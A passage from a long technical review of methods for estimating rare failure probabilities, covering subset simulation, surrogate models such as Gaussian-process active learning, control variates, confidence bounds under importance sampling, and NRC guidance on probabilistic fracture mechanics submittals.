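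In a dissertation on subset simulation, Blandfort finds that the way current implementations define thresholds and select starting points could also make estimates too low, and derives a correction that works for small samples.

Adaptive multilevel splitting can avoid the bias. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proved that the estimate is unbiased when the program can draw replacements exactly from the distribution beyond the current level, which is rarely possible. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proved that the estimate is also unbiased for systems simulated in discrete time steps, with any score and any number of paths, provided the program handles ties between paths correctly.

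An unbiased method can still give misleading results if the score is a poor guide to failure. Most studies may underestimate the failure rate while an occasional one greatly overestimates it, and the average is right only over a great many studies. In experiments, Bréhier and colleagues found that different scores could produce confidence intervals that did not overlap when they ran the algorithm too few times. They recommend comparing several scores. All scores give the same answer on average, so a clear disagreement suggests that the analyst needs more runs.

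### The need for a graded score

The algorithm can only work towards failure if the score distinguishes a near miss from a safe run. For a building, the score might be how far the roof moves in an earthquake. If each run returns only "pass" or "fail" and the failure is one in a million, a first batch of 1,000 runs has about a 99.9% chance of containing no failures. All the runs then tie, and any 100 that the analyst picks as starting points are no closer to failure than the rest. The next batch is another sample from the usage distribution, but a worse one because its runs are correlated. A classifier that labels a language model's answers only as harmful or harmless creates the same problem.

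The score also has to rise along the routes that lead to failure. For a system that evolves over time, the ideal score is the probability of eventually failing from the current state, but an analyst who could calculate that would not need the simulation. Analysts therefore use substitutes, and a bad one can lead the samples away from the failures that matter most. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method* cites published counterexamples in which the estimate does not converge to the true failure probability.

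### Replacing most runs with a fitted model

Even 5,500 runs can be too many. At ten minutes each, they would take 38 days on one computer. The Bayesian version by Bect and colleagues runs the full model at a small number of inputs and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the score at any untested input and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The Markov chains then use the fitted model, which takes little compute to evaluate, and each sample counts according to its estimated probability of exceeding the current threshold.

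At each level, the algorithm runs the full model on new inputs that should most reduce the number of samples placed on the wrong side of the threshold. It raises the threshold once the expected misclassification is small enough, and applies a stricter standard at the final level. In one study of a system with two inputs and a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁹, it needed 61 runs of the full model, 28 of them at the final level.

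On the same problem, with 8,000 samples per level, the method achieved an error of about 10% with an average of 63 full-model runs. If each run took one second, the calculation would take about three minutes, including two for the algorithm's own computations. Ordinary subset simulation would take about 19 hours. The three test problems had only two or six inputs, and the large reduction in runs relied on scores that vary smoothly with the inputs. Bect and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with stricter stopping rules when more runs are possible, to check whether the fitted model leaves out a way for the system to fail.

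## When can a cheap approximation stand in for the full model?

Bect and colleagues replaced most runs of the full model with a fitted surrogate model, an approximation that takes much less computation to run. An analyst can evaluate a surrogate millions of times in minutes, but any error in it carries over into the estimated failure probability.

### The first-order reliability method

The simplest surrogate replaces the edge of the failure region with a straight line, or with a flat plane when there are more than two inputs. This first-order reliability method dates from the 1970s. The analyst converts the inputs to independent standard normal variables, searches for the most likely failure point, and measures its distance from the origin, called the reliability index, β. If the boundary is flat, the failure probability is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds β, written Φ(−β).

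In the earlier example, where failure depends on the sum of 100 inputs, every input is 0.35 at the most likely failure point. That point is 0.35 × √100 = 3.5 from the origin, which gives a failure probability of Φ(−3.5) = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. This result is exact because the boundary is flat, and the only model runs needed are those used to find the point.

Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021) warn in *Active learning for structural reliability* that the method has severe limitations when the boundary is strongly curved or the system can fail in several ways. Suppose a system fails at any point more than 4 units from the origin. With two inputs, the true probability of failure is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times the method's estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With ten inputs, the true probability is about 10%, but the method gives the same estimate as before, so the analyst can't detect the error from the result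 alone.

### Polynomial response surfaces

A response surface predicts the performance score across the whole range of inputs, usually with a polynomial fitted by least squares. Elicson, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Response Surface Methodologies for Passive Safety System Reliability Analysis*, applied this to a hypothetical reactor system that cools the containment building by natural circulation. They simulated a broken steam line with the accident code MAAP5 and counted a run as a failure if the pressure reached 134.7 psi.

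The team narrowed 30 uncertain quantities down to six, including the number of blocked heat-exchanger tubes and the heat still coming from the reactor core. A cubic polynomial in six inputs has 84 coefficients, so fitting it takes at least 84 runs. They cite a guideline of 126 to 252 runs but used 108. They chose the input values deliberately and included the extremes, because polynomials can be badly wrong outside the range of the data.

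Evaluating the polynomial at 500,000 random inputs gave a failure rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. A second surface, made of splines (curves joined end to end) and fitted to 137 runs, gave 3.1 × 10⁻⁴. Evaluating this second surface 500,000 times took 153 seconds of processor time on a laptop.

In one of the 108 runs, the accident code gave a pressure of 134.7 psi, a failure, while the polynomial predicted a safe 124.6 psi. To compensate, the team lowered the failure limit by 1.645 standard deviations of the fitting error, which was 12.7 psi for the polynomial. The polynomial then flagged every failure among the 108 runs, along with a handful of safe runs. Both failure rates include this margin.

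The margin assumes that the fitting errors follow the same bell curve everywhere. This is doubtful because the cubic could not match the steep rise in pressure when the tubes conducted heat poorly, and the team adjusted the fitting data to get reasonable results.

The two rates correspond to about 95 and 155 failures in 500,000 samples, so random sampling error is around 10% in each. Most of the gap between them must therefore come from the surfaces and their margins. Using fifty million samples would give a more precise failure rate for each surface, but it would not bring the two rates closer. A regulator reviewing such a rate would have to judge the fitted surface as well as the accident code.

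### Errors near the failure boundary

Only the surrogate's classification of each input as safe or failed affects the estimate. A large error far from the boundary makes no difference if the classification is still right, but a small error near the boundary can change the estimate substantially. In the earlier example, failure occurs when a standard normal input exceeds 4. If a surrogate puts the boundary at 4.1, an error of 2.5%, its failure probability is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 35% too low.

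Crude sampling of the surrogate cannot reveal this, because the standard error measures only the randomness of the draws. With 500 million draws, the estimate would still be wrong, even though its coefficient of variation would be about 1%.

Comparing the surrogate with the full model at random inputs is not much better, because the two disagree only between 4 and 4.1, where about one random input in 91,000 falls. If the analyst checked 1,000 random inputs, the two would agree on all of them 99% of the time. The analyst has to run the full model close to the boundary, whose location is unknown at the start.

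### Gaussian processes

The Gaussian process, which Bect and colleagues also used, helps to find the boundary because each prediction comes with an estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose the performance score is a safety margin that falls to zero at failure. The model assumes that similar inputs have similar margins. A covariance function, k(x, x′), describes how quickly this similarity fades with distance, and the analyst estimates its settings from the runs. Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C2*, give the predicted margin at an untested input x as

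μ(x) = b + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − b),

and the variance of that prediction as

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

Here y lists the margins from the full-model runs, b is the average level, K contains the covariances between the tested inputs, and k(x) contains the covariances between x and each tested input.

For example, a surrogate might start with an average margin of 3, a standard deviation of 1, and a covariance that falls with distance d as e^(−d²/2). If one run then gives a margin of 0.5, the surrogate predicts 0.5 at that input with no uncertainty. One unit away, the predicted margin is 1.48 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Three units away, the run has almost no influence, and the prediction is about 3 with a standard deviation of about 1.

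### Active learning with AK-MCS

In active learning, the analyst uses the current surrogate to decide where to run the full model next. The best-known version for failure probabilities is AK-MCS, short for active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation, which Echard, Gayton and Lemaire introduced in 2011. Kriging is another name for prediction with a Gaussian process. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a large population of inputs from the usage distribution, without running the full model on them.
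2. Run the full model on a few of these inputs, for example 20, and fit a Gaussian process to the results.
3. Predict the margin at every input in the population. The share with a predicted margin of zero or less is the current estimate of the failure probability.
4. For each input, compute U(x) = |μ(x)| / σ(x), the number of standard deviations between the predicted margin and zero.
5. If every U is at least 2, stop. Otherwise, run the full model at the input with the lowest U, refit the Gaussian process, and return to step 3.

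If the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate, the chance of misclassifying an input is Φ(−U). This is 16% when U is 1 and 2.3% when U is 2. A low U can mean that the input is close to the boundary or that the surrogate's prediction for it is very uncertain.

Jaber and colleagues tested the algorithm on a standard problem with two inputs, four failure boundaries and a failure probability of 4.5 × 10⁻³. Over 50 repeated studies, each with a population of 10,000, the algorithm used a median of 59 full-model runs, and the median estimate was within 1% of the reference value. Individual estimates had a coefficient of variation of 18.5%. Most of this variation came from the population, which contains only about 45 failures and would give a coefficient of variation of about 15% even with perfect classification.

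For much rarer failures, the population would have to be as large as the sample that crude random sampling needs, so later versions draw the population by importance sampling or subset simulation.

### A benchmark of 39 strategies

Moustapha and colleagues treat active learning as a combination of four choices: the surrogate, the sampling method, the rule for picking new runs and the rule for stopping. They combined common options into 39 strategies and tried them on 20 problems, with 2 to 100 inputs and failure probabilities from about 3% down to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. They repeated almost every analysis 15 times, which made about 11,700 analyses in total. Each strategy could add to its starting set at most 100 runs, plus 10 for each input.

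No strategy was best on every problem. The most reliable combination used subset simulation, the U criterion and a surrogate called PC-Kriging, which adds a polynomial trend to a Gaussian process. Ordinary Gaussian processes did poorly with 20 or more inputs. Stopping once the estimate had stabilized saved runs but sometimes ended the search too early. Waiting until the surrogate's error bounds were narrow gave more accurate estimates, but with many inputs those bounds hardly shrank.

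Sampling without a surrogate used the most runs, and more than half of the surrogate strategies were more accurate. Because the surrogate took so little computation to evaluate, subset simulation could use 100,000 samples per level instead of the 1,000 it used with the full model. In a separate blind comparison organised by TNO, a Dutch research institute, the team's preferred approach was the most efficient on 24 of 27 problems.

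In the benchmark, surrogates were never the main cause when a method failed. Some of the sampling methods also failed on the hardest problems when they used the full model. One of these problems had four separate failure regions and a failure probability of 7.8 × 10⁻⁷, and importance sampling around a single point could not solve it.

These results look better partly because the benchmark measured errors in the reliability index β rather than in the failure probability. For most problems, the median error in β was below 1%. But when β is 5, a 1% error changes the failure probability by about 29%, and the 5% error that the team accepted when ranking strategies by number of runs can change it by a factor of 3.5. Nearly all the problems were also explicit formulas; only two used an engineering simulation, which modelled a truss.

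### Stopping before the surrogate has found every failure region

Moustapha and colleagues call the rule that every U must reach 2 extremely conservative, because it often requires more runs than necessary. The rule is conservative only when the surrogate's uncertainty is realistic. In the small example above, an input three units from the only run has a U of about 3, so the algorithm would count it as safe even though the full model has never been run near it.

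When Jaber and colleagues tested a problem with many separate failure regions, the algorithm stopped after a median of 409 runs with an estimate 25.7% too low, because the surrogate's estimated uncertainty was too small in unexplored regions. They propose setting the width of the prediction intervals from the surrogate's errors in predicting each run from the others, and adding runs wherever an interval includes zero. With 525 to 541 runs, this brought the median estimate within 1% of the reference.

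The new intervals also give upper and lower limits on the failure probability, which are described as certified. However, the stricter version guarantees only that 90% of predictions are right on average, and assumes that the algorithm did not choose the runs adaptively. In the problem with four boundaries, failures make up less than 0.5% of the population, so the permitted 10% of wrong predictions could include every failure.

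Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, examined 198 runs of such algorithms in which the surrogate's probability for at least one failure region was wrong by more than a factor of two. Every run underestimated the total failure probability. Most used up their budget without meeting the stopping rule. Seventeen stopped with an error estimate from the surrogate of 2% or less, although their total estimates were between 38% and 89% of the true value.

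The method of choosing the next run also mattered. On three test systems, choosing one run at a time with a gradient-based optimiser left a failure region poorly learned in 59 of 60 studies. Yeh recommends choosing from a random population instead, as AK-MCS does. Because methods that did this produced 13 of the 17 bad estimates, Yeh also recommends checking whether the runs cover every failure region.

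### Correcting the estimate with a control variate

The analyst can avoid relying on the surrogate's classifications by using it as a control variate, a cheap quantity that helps to correct for an unlucky sample. The analyst runs both models on the same N random inputs and computes

p̂ = F − C (S − p_S),

where F is the share of inputs that fail in the full model, S is the share that fail in the surrogate, and p_S is the surrogate's true failure probability, known accurately from millions of cheap draws. If S is above p_S, the sample happens to contain too many surrogate failures and probably too many real ones, so the formula lowers the estimate.

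For any fixed C, the correction averages to zero over repeated studies, so a bad surrogate cannot bias the result. The best C is the covariance of the two outcomes divided by the variance of the surrogate's outcome. The variance of the estimate is then

(1 − ρ²) × p(1 − p)/N,

where ρ is the correlation between failure in the full model and failure in the surrogate. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to 19% of its value under crude random sampling, and a useless surrogate leaves it unchanged. *Sim2Val* (2025) gives the same limit for combining real-world tests with cheaper test platforms. In practice, the analyst has to estimate C from the same runs. If none of them fails in the full model, both C and p̂ come out as zero.

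This correction does little for very rare failures unless the surrogate is extremely accurate. With the surrogate's boundary at 4.1 instead of 4, ρ² is about 0.65, and the number of full-model runs needed for a 10% coefficient of variation falls from 3.2 million to 1.1 million. Even a boundary at 4.01 would require about 130,000 runs. The correction removes the bias that remained after 500 million surrogate draws, but the full-model runs still have to include some failures.

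Importance sampling can bring it there. With the proposal centred at 4, the example needed 450 runs. Also using the surrogate with its boundary at 4.1 as a control variate reduces this to about 290.

A surrogate can also help to choose the proposal distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses one to direct sampling towards likely failures, with importance weights correcting for the changed sampling distribution. A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise, but the outcomes still come from the full model.

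Replacing the full model entirely is safer when the analyst has a bound on the surrogate's error. *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (2026) does this for planned movements that must be checked quickly, using a worst-case error bound computed in advance to keep the certificate conservative. Elicson and colleagues used a similar margin on pressure, but they based it on the typical size of the fitting errors, so the largest error could exceed it.

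### A-basis and B-basis values

Aircraft certification uses two standard lower limits for material strength. At least 99% of the population must exceed the A-basis value and at least 90% must exceed the B-basis value, both with 95% confidence. By Wilks' formula, the lowest of 299 random results gives an A-basis value, and the lowest of 29 gives a B-basis value.

*Efficient Estimation of A-basis and B-Basis Value under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Donfack-Siewe, Morio and colleagues, 2026), a study from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, estimates these values from simulations. It uses a surrogate as a control variate for a percentile, a technique taken from *Controlled stratification for quantile estimation* (Cannamela, Garnier and Iooss, 2008). The variance is again multiplied by 1 − ρ².

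Unlike in the earlier examples, importance sampling is used here to reuse one set of full-model runs across many usage distributions. The team estimates the usage distribution from a limited number of physical measurements, so it resamples those measurements 1,000 times, fits a new distribution each time, and reweights the same runs to match each one. It also resamples the runs and varies the surrogate, and it takes the confidence bound from the spread of the resulting percentiles.

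The first test case was a formula for the bending of a beam with five uncertain inputs. These are the variances of the estimated percentiles:

| Runs for the estimate | Measurements | Runs to fit the surrogate | 1st percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 700 | 3 | 1.47 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 700 | 70 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 0.53 | 1.70 |
| 300 | 30 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 300 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
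| 300 | 300 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Better surrogates cut the variance by 15–39% for the 1st percentile and by 44–58% for the 10th, but they required 67 to 97 more runs of the full model. In the first pair of rows, using the 67 extra runs for ordinary sampling could have cut the variance by up to 40%, about as much as the better surrogate did for the 1st percentile. The better surrogate had a clearer advantage for the 10th percentile.

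All 12 confidence intervals contained the true percentile. This is weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough, since intervals that contain the true value only 90% of the time would still all contain it in 28% of such tests.

The second case was the main cargo door of a future Airbus aircraft. Small gaps at the door's attachment points affect the forces those points carry in flight. The aircraft was not yet in production, so the team used measurements from other aircraft to gauge how much the gaps vary. They had 999 runs of a structural model, of which they used 649 for the estimate and up to 350 to fit the surrogate.

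With only 10 measurements of each gap, the input distribution was the main source of uncertainty, and more simulation would have helped little. With 600 measurements and a poor surrogate, the limited number of runs mattered most. Donfack-Siewe and colleagues conclude that engineers can use fast surrogates in this way with "no risk of underestimating structural loads". The control variate supports this only for errors in the surrogate, because it cannot correct the structural model or the assumed distribution of the gaps. The team also acknowledges that resampling 10 measurements may understate how much the gaps vary.

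## How does a biased sample yield a confidence bound, and do regulators accept it?

By Wilks' formula, the highest of 59 random runs is an upper bound on the 0.95-quantile with 95% confidence, because each run has a 95% chance of falling below that quantile. Importance sampling changes that chance. *Efficient Monte Carlo methods for estimating failure probabilities* (Alban, Darji and colleagues, 2017) describes this rank-based method as valid for simple random sampling.

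For a standard normal variable, the 0.95-quantile is 1.645. If the analyst draws from a proposal centred at 4, about 99% of draws exceed 1.645, and the highest of 59 draws averages about 6.3, which is a valid upper bound but far too high to be useful. If the analyst misjudges which direction is dangerous and centres the proposal at −1, all 59 draws fall below 1.645 in 79% of studies, so the supposed 95% confidence is only 21%.

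Importance weights correct the average, but they do not make the rank argument valid for a biased sample. That argument relies on the number of runs above the quantile following a binomial distribution, which is true under crude random sampling for any system with a continuous output. With importance sampling, the analyst adds up the weights of those runs instead, and the distribution of that sum depends on the system and the proposal distribution, so a confidence bound requires other assumptions.

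### The normal approximation

The textbook bound for crude random sampling, 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, also works for weighted draws. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. If s is the standard deviation of the importance weights in the sample, with non-failures counted as zero, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is

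p̂ + 1.645 s/√N.

In the earlier example, where a standard normal input above 4 causes failure, 450 draws from a proposal centred at 4 give a standard error of about 10%. A typical bound is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with a true failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The number of draws the approximation needs depends on the weights. The proposal centred at 8 rarely produces moderate failures. With 450 draws from it, the estimate and its standard error are usually both too small, and the "95%" bound exceeds the true value in only about one study in six.

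A bound on a quantile, such as the peak temperature that 95% of runs stay below, takes one more step. The analyst estimates the quantile as the lowest temperature at which the weighted share of hotter runs is no more than 5%. The bound adds

1.645 s/(h√N),

where s now describes the weighted outcomes above the estimated quantile and h is the probability density of the temperature there. A low density makes the bound wider, because a small error in the estimated probability then corresponds to a large change in temperature. The analyst has to estimate h as well, and Alban and colleagues cite an earlier method that uses finite differences, meaning the slope between two nearby points.

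Importance sampling can make this bound much tighter than Wilks'. For the standard normal variable, 59 draws from a proposal centred at 1.645 give an average bound of about 1.79, compared with 2.31 for the highest of 59 crude runs. However, the confidence level is no longer exact. If the regulator has already fixed the limit, as with 2200 °F, the analyst can skip estimating h and check whether the upper bound on the probability of exceeding it is below 5%.

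### Repeating the whole procedure

The samples in subset simulation are correlated, so the formula for independent draws gives the wrong standard error. The analyst can instead run the entire procedure several times with different random seeds and treat each final estimate as one observation. With b repetitions, an average estimate p̄ and a standard deviation S between the estimates, the upper bound is

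p̄ + t S/√b.

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in S. For 95% confidence, t is 6.31 with two repetitions, 2.13 with five and 1.83 with ten. In the power-grid study by Liu and colleagues, subset simulation had a coefficient of variation of 33%. Ten repetitions, or about 37,000 runs, would typically put the bound about 19% above the average estimate.

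The number of repetitions can be small, but each repetition must contain enough samples for its estimate to be approximately normal. Alban and colleagues give this result for repeated Latin hypercube samples, described below, and suggest ten repetitions as an example. The bound is exact only if the estimates are exactly normal and centred on the true value.

Wilks' argument does work on repeated estimates, but it bounds the estimator's median, not the true failure probability. The highest of five independent estimates exceeds that median with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, whatever the distribution of the estimates. But estimates of rare failures often have a long upper tail, so the median can be well below the true failure probability even when the estimates are correct on average.

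Repetitions also can't reveal an error that they all share. In Owen's example, the cross-entropy method found only one of two failure regions. Ten repetitions of it could agree closely and still give a bound that is too low.

### Bounds that hold for any number of draws

If the weights of failing draws cannot exceed a known cap B, the analyst can use bounds that are valid for any sample size. These finite-sample bounds guarantee at least 95% confidence, and usually give more. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives

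p̂ + B √(ln 20/(2N)).

This bound depends only on the cap, so it is equally wide whether the weights are nearly equal or vary widely. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance of the observed results. In the version that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, it is

p̂ + √(2s² ln 40/N) + 7B ln 40/(3(N − 1)).

The last term protects against large weights that the sample happened to miss. It shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the term before it, so the cap matters less in large samples.

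In the worked example, failures occur only above 4, and no failure has a weight above 0.00034 under the proposal centred at 4. An analyst who did not know where failures begin could not use this cap. Taking 10% of the draws from the usage distribution, as in Hesterberg's defensive mixture, would guarantee a cap of 10 instead. These are typical 95% upper bounds when the true failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵:

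| Method | Cap on the weights | 450 draws | 45,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | none needed | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.00034 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hoeffding | 0.00034 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Empirical Bernstein | 10 | 0.19 | 0.0019 |
| Hoeffding | 10 | 0.58 | 0.058 |

A guarantee that holds for any sample size requires few extra draws with the low cap, but with a cap of 10 it requires more than importance sampling saves. The empirical Bernstein bound would then need about 1.3 million draws to show that this system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴. With 100,000 crude Monte Carlo runs and an exact binomial bound, the analyst would be able to show this about four times in five.

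A sharper formula could reduce the 1.3 million but not eliminate the problem. If the main proposal never reaches a failure region that has probability 10⁻⁴ in use, only the 10% of draws from the usage distribution can land there. The analyst would then need about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding the region, compared with 30,000 under crude random sampling. Importance sampling therefore saves draws only when the analyst knows something about where failures can occur, and a confidence bound that doesn't use this knowledge loses the saving.

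### Stopping when the result looks good

Like Wilks' test, all these bounds require a sample size fixed in advance. Checking a normal bound once gives a 5% chance of passing a system whose failure probability is exactly at the limit. Checking it five times at equal intervals, and stopping as soon as it falls below the limit, raises that chance to about 13%.

Stopping importance sampling once the estimated standard error is small tends to give estimates that are too low, because samples that missed the heavily weighted failures look the most precise.

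One remedy is to plan five checks and use a 99% bound at each, which limits the total chance of a false pass to at most 5%. This widens the margin above the estimate by about 41% for the normal bound and 24% for Hoeffding's. The normal bound is still approximate, while Hoeffding's still holds at any sample size. The same correction works for the empirical Bernstein bound and the bound from repetitions. Another option is a confidence sequence, a series of wider bounds that remain valid however often the analyst checks them.

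Stopping rules inside a repetition are less of a problem. Subset simulation, for example, sets the number of levels during each run, and the spread between repetitions includes the effect of that choice. The analyst still has to fix the number of repetitions in advance, and averaging them does not remove any bias the inner rule causes.

When the proposal changes during the study, the bounds apply to a new final batch, as in the cross-entropy method, if the analyst sets its size in advance. A version of Hoeffding's inequality also covers proposals that depend on earlier draws, if the cap holds in every round.

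### Three methods combined in a nuclear safety study

Alban and colleagues developed confidence bounds for the newer nuclear framework with random loads and capacities. Two pilot studies under that framework had estimated failure probabilities without describing how to construct an upper confidence bound. The team combined three ways of reducing the variance:

- **Stratified sampling** divides an accident into scenarios with known probabilities, samples each scenario separately, and weights the results by those probabilities.
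- **Latin hypercube sampling** spreads the draws evenly over each input. With 100 runs, it divides an input's range into 100 equally likely slices, uses each slice once, and pairs the slices of different inputs at random.
- **Conditional Monte Carlo** replaces a pass or fail with a calculated probability. Once a run has produced a load, the analyst calculates the chance that a random capacity is no higher than it.

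One example in the 2016 paper by Alban and colleagues is a station blackout, in which a nuclear plant loses its alternating-current power. The accident has four scenarios, depending partly on whether a safety relief valve closes or sticks open. One scenario has a probability of about 0.0019, so 10,000 crude runs would include it about 19 times. With stratified sampling, the analyst could give that scenario 2,500 runs and multiply its estimated failure rate by 0.0019.

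The other two methods, Latin hypercube sampling and conditional Monte Carlo, work especially well together. Latin hypercube sampling reduces the variance most when the result is close to a sum of separate effects from each input. A result that can only be 0 or 1 is usually far from such a sum. Conditional Monte Carlo replaces it with a probability, which changes more smoothly and is often closer.

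A small calculation illustrates this. Let the load depend equally on two independent normal inputs, and let the capacity be normal with the same spread as the load. These are the approximate numbers of runs needed for a coefficient of variation of 10%, using large-sample formulas:

| Method | Failure probability 5% | Failure probability 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude random sampling | 1,900 | 1,000,000 |
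| Latin hypercube sampling | 1,200 | 970,000 |
| Conditional Monte Carlo | 390 | 23,000 |
| Both | 96 | 18,500 |

At a failure probability of 5%, adding Latin hypercube sampling to conditional Monte Carlo cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of four. At a probability of one in 10,000, it cuts them by only a fifth, because failure then requires an unusual combination of inputs, and spreading out each input separately does little to produce one. Conditional Monte Carlo helps in both cases, but only because the capacity is random with a known distribution. If the limit were fixed at 2200 °F, there would be no random capacity to average over.

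Alban and colleagues proved that, in large samples, adding Latin hypercube sampling to stratified sampling reduces the variance of the estimate, and that adding conditional Monte Carlo reduces it further. In their experiments on an artificial power-plant model, the three methods together had a substantially lower variance than stratified sampling alone. They caution that this combination may not be enough for failure probabilities below about 10⁻⁴, for which they suggest other methods, including subset simulation.

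Their upper bounds are also valid only in the limit of many total runs. For stratified sampling alone, they use the normal approximation, which needs many runs in every scenario and so limits how many scenarios the analyst can use. Runs within a Latin hypercube sample are not independent, so they generate several independent samples and apply the Student's t bound to the estimates from each. The system passes if the bound is below the regulator's limit.

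### What the NRC asks of applicants

The NRC accepts importance sampling and surrogate models in at least one area, probabilistic fracture mechanics, which estimates the chance that a crack in a pipe or pressure vessel grows until the component leaks or breaks. The agency issued Regulatory Guide 1.245 and a technical report, NUREG/CR-7278, in a 2022 Federal Register notice, *Preparing Probabilistic Fracture Mechanics Submittals*. The guide describes what NRC staff consider an acceptable application, but companies do not have to follow it.

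The agency later drafted a revision, also titled *Preparing Probabilistic Fracture Mechanics Submittals* (2025). It said the changes were in the parts on regulatory context and information for NRC staff, so the requests about sampling are probably the same as in the 2022 guide. Applicants who use importance sampling should justify their proposal distribution. Those who use a surrogate should describe its form, its assumptions, and how they fitted and validated it. If the surrogate produces the failure estimate, they should also measure its error and add it to the uncertainty of the result.

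How much evidence the NRC wants about sampling error depends on the method and on how far the estimate is below the limit:

| Distance below the limit | Neither importance sampling nor a surrogate | Importance sampling or a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| At least a factor of 10 | No formal analysis if the error is clearly small | One method of measuring the error |
| Less than a factor of 10 | Two methods | Two methods |

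The applicant also has to explain why any measured error is small enough for the purpose. In a footnote, the NRC excludes pass-or-fail outputs from the most lenient category unless the analysis separates natural randomness from lack of knowledge. This exclusion matters for rare failures. If 1,000 crude runs produce no ruptures, the estimate of zero is more than a factor of ten below any limit, but the 95% upper bound of 0.3% could be far above it.

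The table does not specify a confidence level or a formula for the bound, and the guide does not set acceptable failure probabilities. In its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide (DG)-1382* (2022), the NRC explained that acceptable probabilities depend too much on the application for a general guide to set them. A company can therefore follow the guide without producing anything as definite as a 95/95 result.

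Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories and the NRC warn in the technical report *Technical Basis for the use of Probabilistic Fracture Mechanics in Regulatory Applications* that a poor proposal can increase the variance, especially when the analyst changes the distributions of many inputs. They recommend several checks, including increasing the sample size until the estimate is stable and repeating the calculation with new random seeds. Repetition works with any sampling scheme but takes a lot of computation. Bootstrapping, which resamples the existing results, takes less computation when the model is slow, but it can be inaccurate for rare failures and does not work for a single Latin hypercube sample.

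### The xLPR code

xLPR, short for Extremely Low Probability of Rupture, is a computer code for estimating the chance that reactor pipes leak or break. In a draft of the technical report, the NRC listed it as an approved code, along with FAVOR, which covers reactor vessels, and a third code called SRRA. Applicants who use an approved code within its validated range have less to prove about the software.

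The NRC explained in its replies to comments that no specific document grants this approval to xLPR or FAVOR, and that the code manuals describe the validated ranges. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, noted that the developers had not tested every xLPR module with a quantitative measure of fit and had also used plots, operating experience, other software and engineering judgment. The NRC agreed to allow the same flexibility for models used outside their validated range.

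A confidence bound on xLPR's output would cover only the error from the limited number of runs. The evidence for the crack models is separate. An applicant who uses importance sampling with xLPR would also still have to justify the proposal distribution.

### Does adaptive sampling count as importance sampling?

In September 2025, Cédric Sallaberry of the engineering company Structural Integrity Associates submitted a public comment on the draft revision. In his comment, *Review of U.S NRC Draft Regulatory Guide (DG)-1422 Revision 1*, he pointed out that the NRC had not listed adaptive sampling and asked whether it belonged in the importance sampling category.

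The answer affects how much an applicant has to show. The technical report lists adaptive sampling separately from importance sampling. If the guide made the same distinction, an adaptive method with a continuous output and a tenfold margin could fall into the category that needs no formal analysis of sampling error. That would treat subset simulation like crude random sampling, which would make little sense because its samples are correlated and its error is harder to calculate. But treating it as importance sampling would also be awkward, because the applicant would have to justify a proposal distribution that the method does not explicitly define.

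Sallaberry also asked what counts as a surrogate. FAVOR and xLPR arguably contain surrogates already, because they use models fitted to more detailed calculations. He asked how to apply the tenfold margin when a study finds no failures, and whether the applicant should then compare an upper confidence bound with the limit. This bound is easy to calculate for crude random sampling, and using it would prevent a small sample from passing just because it contained no failures.

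The NRC dropped the draft revision of its guide on 5 June 2026, leaving these questions unsettled (*Draft Regulatory Guide*, Federal Register, 2026). After reviewing the comments, its staff found that the draft lacked the clarity they wanted and that the expected benefit did not justify further work. The original Regulatory Guide 1.245 from January 2022 therefore remains in force. The agency encourages applicants to meet with its staff before they submit, and those who want to use subset simulation can raise its classification then.

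## When do these methods report a failure rate that is too low?

Suppose a system has one standard normal input, X, and fails when X is above 4 or below −3.9. The upper failure region has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower one 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the true failure probability is 8.0 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who knows only about the upper region takes 450 importance sampling draws from the earlier proposal, a normal distribution centred at 4. The estimated rate will almost always be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 10%. A typical 95% upper confidence bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the true rate.

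Covering both regions would take hardly any extra work if the analyst knew that the lower region existed. A proposal that takes half its draws from a normal distribution centred at 4 and half from one centred at −3.9 needs about 470 draws to reach a coefficient of variation of 10%.

### Unbiased, but wrong in every realistic study

The estimate is unbiased because the proposal's density is above zero everywhere. However, a draw from the proposal falls below −3.9 with a probability of only 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so only about one study in 1.6 trillion would contain such a draw. The draw's weight would be in the tens of billions, and the estimated failure probability in that study would be about 77 million on average. Averaged over 1.6 trillion studies, that estimate contributes 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is the amount missing from the other studies' estimates.

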